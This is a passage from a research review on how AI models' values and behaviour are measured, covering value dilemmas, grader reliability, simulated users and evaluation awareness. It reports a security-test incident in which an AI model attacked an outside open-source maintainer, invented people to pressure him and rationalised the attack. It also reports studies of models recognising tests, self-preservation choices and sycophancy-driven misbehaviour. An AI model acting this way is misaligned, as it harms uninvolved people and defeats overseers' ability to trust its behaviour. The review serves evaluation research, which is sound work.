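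A better test used HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests, such as those about cybercrime or misinformation. None of these requests appear in the dilemmas. Across 28 models with published HarmBench scores, the ratings of six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety, where about one would be expected to by chance. Models that favoured privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to be safer, while those that favoured sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to be less safe.

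Few value tests have any evidence of this kind, but it has two weaknesses. The six correlations are not independent evidence, because one value can gain points only if another loses them. Chiu and colleagues also don't adjust for a model's maker or general ability. A company that trains its models hard to refuse harmful requests might also train them to be careful with private data, and a model's preference for privacy would then predict its safety without causing it.

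The "revealed" preferences are still choices among written options. In economics, a preference is revealed when a buyer gives up money for something, whereas a model that answers "Action 1" gives up nothing. The test also identifies the problem and the possible responses for the model. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher has instructions to give only technical feedback, and a student's essay contains a coded cry for help about life at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Because the dilemma states that the essay contains a cry for help, it doesn't test whether the model would have noticed. The options also leave out asking the student, which many teachers would do first.

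### Advice compared with people's choices

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) let models answer in their own words. Their test, STAR, starts from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. One statement describes trying to put yourself in someone's shoes when you are upset with them. A chatbot has nobody to be upset with, so the researchers rewrote this as a statement that the model advises people who are upset to do so.

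A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each of 155 such statements. In each scenario, a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. Ten other people then picked the better action in each.

Twenty-five models answered every scenario 20 times, and Gemini 3 Flash identified which of the two actions each answer recommended. This task is easy, and the researchers found no errors in a sample of 100. The format is still close to forced choice, because the user's question typically names both actions and the prompt tells the model to recommend only one. That instruction rules out the balanced answers that the models tested by Röttger and colleagues often gave when they were not forced to choose.

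When at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some of the strongest models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse, and where agreement was below 90% they often matched people little more than by chance. The table gives three of the researchers' examples.

| The user's situation | People's choice | A model's advice |
|---|---|---|
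| A cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule | Wait (100%) | Book it now (Grok 4) |
| A manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is | Hide the fear (90%) | Admit it (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| A colleague is spreading lies about the user in an office that dislikes conflict | Confront the colleague now (80%) | Let it go (Gemini 3 Flash) |

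The second example fits a pattern that Taubenfeld and colleagues saw in several models, which encouraged people to express emotions where most people preferred composure. Some managers would defend Claude's advice in this example, so it is hard to call it an error, but the booking advice is harder to defend.

Ten people are also a small sample. If 65% of the population preferred an action, eight or more of ten people would still pick it about a quarter of the time. Some of the consensus is therefore weaker than it looks, especially where agreement was only 80%. The models did better where agreement was higher.

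Models differed most from people where people disagreed. Even when people split evenly, a model gave the same advice in more than 91% of its answers on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average, while ten models choosing at random between two options would average 62%. An adviser who slightly prefers one option can reasonably recommend it every time, and Taubenfeld and colleagues don't argue that a model should vary its advice to match public opinion. The agreement between models is more concerning, because a user who asks another chatbot for a second opinion will probably get the same advice.

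STAR also compares advice with self-description. The researchers asked the models how far they agreed with the 155 statements. They used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that an obviously right answer would not hide a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That contrast depends partly on how tempting the impulsive actions were. Comparing models with each other avoids this problem, and the models that described themselves as more impulsive, empathetic or assertive often did not give advice that was more so. This agrees with the questionnaire results of Song and colleagues and of Contreras, even though STAR's statements describe the same advice that the scenarios test.

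### Stated values and written replies

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) measured the gap between the values a model states and the actions it chooses in the same situation. It covered 56 values in each of 132 combinations of country and topic, such as health in Nigeria. For each value in each combination, a model stated whether it agreed with the value and separately chose between two actions, with 14,784 actions in total. In the Nigerian health scenario, GPT-4o mini rejected social power but chose the action that expressed it.

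The alignment scores were low, at 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5, but they make the gap between stated views and chosen actions look larger than it is. The two conflicted in only 1,144 of GPT-4o mini's 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. The scores are F1 scores, which depend heavily on the less common answer, and for GPT-4o mini that answer was rejecting a value.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) replaced the choice between two actions with a written reply. Their framework, VALDI, has 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance, drawn partly from six existing datasets, including AIRiskDilemmas. The scenarios never name a value, and the model does three tasks for each one.

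- It states whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values.
- It replies to the user directly.
- It works through four steps of reasoning and then replies.

Two OpenAI models then label which values each reply encourages or discourages. The alignment rate is an F1 score averaged over the three possible stances, so a perfect match scores 1. The table covers the same 500 scenarios for every model.

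| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance but were far from a perfect match. Reasoning first made the match slightly worse for three of them and slightly better for Gemini 3 Flash. These differences are small but would rarely arise by chance. The test used one fixed reasoning procedure, so it doesn't show what happens in models that have learned to reason at length before they answer.

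The researchers' second measure makes the gap easier to picture. With +1 for encourage, 0 for neutral and −1 for discourage, the distance between the stated values v and the values a in the reply is

distance = (1/20) × Σ |v − a|

with the sum taken over the ten values. Suppose a user wonders whether to leave a secure job. The model states that advice should encourage self-direction, security, benevolence and achievement, but its reply discusses only independence and savings. Benevolence and achievement are each one step off, so the distance is 2/20, or 0.10. Over all 4,941 scenarios, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.169 for direct replies and 0.179 after reasoning. That is about 3.4 steps per scenario, and reasoning added only 0.2.

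The example also shows a weakness of the measure, which treats a reply that doesn't mention a value as neutral toward it. A good reply may leave out benevolence because the question has little to do with other people. The judge also makes errors, and its agreement with human labels was about 0.62, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 between two people. Even a model that followed its stated values perfectly would therefore not score 1. These problems affect the size of the gap more than the comparison between the two kinds of reply.

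Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the reply into line with the model's values. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over. The researchers suspect that training to give socially acceptable answers filters out the self-interested values. But people also consider things that they leave out of their advice, so omitting a value from the reply is not in itself a failure.

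Correcting the reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. When a second system compared GPT-4o's direct replies with its stated values and rewrote the replies, alignment rose from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Editing only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. The rewriting system and the final scoring used the same judge, and this overlap favours the rewritten replies. However, people who compared the versions without knowing which was which also found the rewritten replies closer to the stated values in about two thirds of the comparisons they could decide.

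### Moral judgement and conduct in a security test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how models acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

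During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief explained its conduct. The researchers replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code, when it was working from a written summary of its actions so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

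With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the researchers detected no drop in attacks as the evidence of harm grew, and even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack had a large effect, reducing this to 3 of 25 runs.

In this experiment, knowing Mythos 5's moral judgement would not have helped anyone predict its conduct. Moral judgements did not help tell models apart either. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all consistently answered that the attack would cause harm, so a moral test made up of such questions would have given all six full marks. But Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, while the other five often did.

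The size of the gap between models' answers and their actions depends on how the question is worded, and so does "what the model believes about its target". When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but at most a slight one in the other models.

One possible explanation is that the direct question prompts the model to think of something it would not have thought of otherwise. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about real-world harm. The direct question therefore helps the model in the same way that a situational judgment item helps a test-taker by listing apologising among the options. This makes the answer to the direct question evidence of the model's competence, while the replay is evidence of its disposition.

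Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons, such as that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers also use. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer really was a person, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Claude models did, which a lack of ability can't easily explain. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check this without access to the training process.

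Mythos 5 attacked in every replay, but this doesn't show how often it attacks people, because the researchers replayed a run that had already gone badly wrong. In 34 of the 43 original runs, the model took no unsanctioned action. The conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, and no instruction ruled out deceiving outsiders. In some runs, an error in the task description led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, although it also misbehaved in some runs without that error. UK AISI cannot yet say how likely such conduct is in other contexts.

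To look beyond the one run, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began after several failed attempts and had a permitted target. The table shows how often models tried to attack an outsider and, when they didn't, the main reason they gave for stopping.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
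| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The problem therefore occurs in more than one model and more than one run, although all the scenarios concern cybersecurity. Low rates are also hard to interpret. The newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, which may partly explain their restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so its 0% rate doesn't show what it would do if an attack were easy.

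## How far open-ended and behavioural scores can be trusted

Language models usually grade the answers in free-text and conversational tests, and they often play the user too. Their errors add to the error in the score.

### Language models as graders

*JuICE* (2026) tests how well language models find cultural mistakes in long answers. Three models wrote stories, ideas and advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers and two other models marked passages that seemed wrong. A passage counted as an error only if every person who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers. One answer, for example, described jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies.

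Ten models then tried to find these errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51. It found 55% of the listed errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were on the list. The table shows how the six best graders did on different kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Share found by the six best graders |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36% to 72% |
| Wrong facts about a culture | 38% to 69% |
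| Wrong connotation, as with the jasmine | 25% to 55% |
| Missing context that the answer needed | 19% to 31% |

The list is not complete, so some of the graders' "false alarms" may be real errors. People also missed many errors. On their own they found an average of 2.26 per answer, while the final list has about seven, so the models must have found many that people confirmed only after seeing them. Still, a benchmark that relies on such a grader will probably give too high a score to answers that leave out something important. Giving one grader, Gemma 4, definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share of errors it found only from 34% to 39%, and a larger share of its flags were wrong.

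### Agreement beyond chance

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines 26 benchmarks on how chatbots affect people, for example whether a model helps a student think or simply does the work. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each of 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models showed a particular behaviour. Outside experts reviewed a sample, and the judge agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

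Kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These invented counts for 36 conversations give exactly the reported figures.

| | Experts pass it | Experts fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 15 | 3 |
| Judge fails it | 3 | 15 |

The judge and the experts agree on 30 of the 36 conversations, or 83.3%. Each passes half of them, and two graders who each passed half at random would agree 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.667.

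Now suppose the experts pass 30 of the 36 conversations and a judge passes all of them. Agreement is still 83.3%, but chance agreement is also 83.3%, so kappa is 0.

High raw agreement can therefore mean little when almost everything passes. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 simulated mental health conversations. Its judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of ratings overall and on every rating of clinical judgement. But the tested models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement, so a judge that always gave full marks would probably have looked nearly as good. Scores for how well models explored a risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, and the judge matched the consensus on 87.0% of those ratings. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other less often overall (89.4%) than the judge agreed with the consensus, but that doesn't make the judge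 better than a clinician, because a consensus evens out individual mistakes.

The 83.3% in ImpactBench rests on little data. Several experts rated the same conversation in only 36 cases, which covered four of the 809 criteria and came from an earlier set of models. If all 36 count, a rough 95% interval runs from 68% to 92%. The experts also disagreed with one another. On whether a model supported a learner step by step, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44.4% of the time, and a kappa-like measure of agreement among several graders was only 0.121. Some reviewers distinguished supporting a learner's reasoning from just giving step-by-step instructions. A better grader can't settle whether such instructions are enough, because that depends on what "supporting learning" means. Open-ended tests avoid the problem of a disputed answer key, but experts may still disagree about the criteria.

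The judge was not fully consistent either. It graded the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them.

Random errors of this kind do less damage to comparisons than one might expect. Suppose a judge is wrong about one conversation in six, equally often for every model and in both directions. A model that truly passes a share t of its conversations then scores

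observed pass rate = (5/6) × t + (1/6) × (1 − t)

If a grader makes random errors in 17% of its judgements, a model that always behaves well would score about 83% and one that never does would score about 17%. Such errors shrink real differences between models by about a third, but on average they don't create differences. In ImpactBench, the best model avoided harmful behaviours in 68.4% of conversations and the worst in 29.8%, a gap that random grading errors are unlikely to explain.

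Errors that favour particular models are more serious. GPT-5.6 Luna judged ten models, including itself, and came second, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same family. FACET's judge marked down long replies, while DistressBench tended to reward them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which compares 20 models on 610 conversations, uses three judges from different companies. This makes the scores less dependent on one judge's bias, though all three could share a bias.

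### Simulated users

In ImpactBench, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, with a hidden goal of making the tested model fail. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure job and an offer in another city. Terra first suggested a way to compare them. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers counted this as taking over the user's decision, but many real users would have accepted the first reply.

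Ten experts from the project rated 81.4% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 70.9%. The pass rates therefore describe how models perform under pressure, and the researchers warn against reading them as the frequency of failures in ordinary use. No model passed any conversation on one group of seven harmful behaviours, which involve interfering with users' planning. The researchers want to check the criteria and verdicts before blaming the models.

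Comparing simulated users with real ones is hardest in the most important cases. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real people in 50 conversations with a mental health chatbot, and the wording overlapped substantially. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated patients talk like people who are suicidal or live with a violent partner.

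*Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluation that used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them meant to be difficult cases. To make the simulations more realistic, the nonprofit Transluce used anonymised insights from OpenAI and Anthropic into how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

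Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own death, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. A test that only had models judge whether a message showed suicide risk would miss this, because the problem appears when the user presents the matter as a writing task.

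Testing every model with the same simulated users has an advantage over studying actual conversations, where problems and wording vary from user to user. It makes the difference between old and new models more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which depend on how difficult the simulated users are.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) also presents an open benchmark that goes beyond emergencies to include everyday stress and difficult relationships, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. A bulletin from the Chinese news site DoNews, *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted scoring criteria, or a little over four per conversation. OpenAI describes the conversations as realistic, but if they are synthetic, they need the same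 comparison with real users as any other simulation.

### The model and the product

Most researchers test a model through its API, which lets developers send messages to the model directly. A consumer app can add standing instructions, memory, filters and warning banners, so the model may behave differently there. ImpactBench tested only APIs, and its weakest results were on learning, where models avoided harmful behaviours in 16.3% of conversations. It did not test the special modes that some apps have for learning or for children, so a school that uses one can't assume that the 16.3% applies to it.

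OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs. This is some reassurance that API results on mental health also apply to the apps. But a reply that omits a crisis line does less harm if the app displays one beside it. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so its comparison of old and new models is incomplete.

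Even when a model is tested through an API, its score applies only to the set-up tested. Vowels and colleagues tested 125 configurations of 33 models, with different instructions and reasoning settings. Instructions to act therapeutically mainly helped the weaker models, and more reasoning did not improve scores on average. A developer who reports only the best configuration may therefore mislead people about what users get.

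### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing a 2026 Anthropic document, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was in a test. As in the AI Security Institute's investigation, such a model's good behaviour might not continue outside the test.

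A model may suspect that it is being evaluated without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a marker in its output that indicates this awareness. The marker became more common when a line added to the instructions said the scenario was an evaluation, and almost disappeared when the line said it was not. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that a model can be evaluated while in deployment.

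*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour by changing their internal activity to raise or lower that awareness. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, raising awareness cut the rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%. Lowering it hardly changed the rate, perhaps because the model had shown few signs of awareness before the change. In Qwen3 30B, raising awareness cut the rate from 33.2% to 22.4%, but lowering it also cut the rate, to 27.0%, which suggests that the intervention itself disturbed the model. The experiment gives some evidence that awareness of being tested can improve behaviour, but no evidence that it had improved these two models' original scores.

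Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models trained to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test. A sycophantic model might then misbehave to match what the researcher seems to want. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than the score suggests.

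None of this favours multiple choice for measuring values, because a questionnaire with a five-point scale is easier to recognise as a test than a request for help with an essay. Awareness of being tested matters less for knowledge items with keyed answers, because trying harder doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks.

### Choosing and combining formats

| Format | Model outputs per result | Repeatability | Coverage | Ease of audit |
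|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed item | 1 | The key is fixed, but the model's choice can vary | Many narrow skills and facts | Anyone can inspect the question and key |
| Forced choice on values | 1 | The choice can depend on wording and order | Many topics, but only the options offered | Easy to count, hard to interpret |
| Free text with an LLM judge | 2 | Both the answer and the grade can vary | What the model thinks of and leaves out | Requires reading the answer, criteria and verdict |
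| Simulated conversation with an LLM judge | Up to 13 in ImpactBench | The user, the replies and the grade can vary | Behaviour over several turns, in fewer situations | Requires reading long transcripts |

The 13 outputs are six user messages, six replies and one verdict. All of ImpactBench could therefore have required about 630,000 outputs, while the 2,860 questions in ToMBench need one output each per model. Human grading takes far more work. Clinicians completed 478 ratings of 107 items each for Vowels and colleagues.

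Publishing a test's materials makes it easier to audit but also easier to train for. Transluce published its transcripts, personas, criteria and more than a million judging results, so critics can look for mistakes. Vowels and colleagues keep their prompts and transcripts private to stop developers from optimising for them, so outsiders have to take more of the process on trust.

Multiple choice is still better for quick checks of specific knowledge, such as which emergency number applies in a country or whether a gift breaks a taboo. Even the best graders in *JuICE* missed almost a third of the factual errors about a culture, whereas scoring against a correct answer key identifies every wrong choice. Multiple-choice tests also suit checks after each model update. They are the realistic format when the actual task is to choose from a list, such as sorting messages into five levels of urgency.

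Using the formats together could show where a model fails. For example, a tester could ask a model about 100 gift taboos with answer options, rotating their order, and then ask about the same taboos without options. Simulated users could then ask for gift ideas in the consumer app without mentioning the taboos. If the model recognised 90 taboos, recalled 70 without options and respected 40 in its advice, it would have broken at least 30 taboos that it could recall. Teaching it more facts would not fix those errors.

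Two or more people from each country would grade a random sample of the advice, and the tester would publish their agreement with the judge on each criterion, including kappa. The tester would also repeat some conversations with stronger and weaker signs that they are tests. Where users have agreed to share real requests for gift ideas, the same graders could check whether the model breaks as many taboos when answering them.
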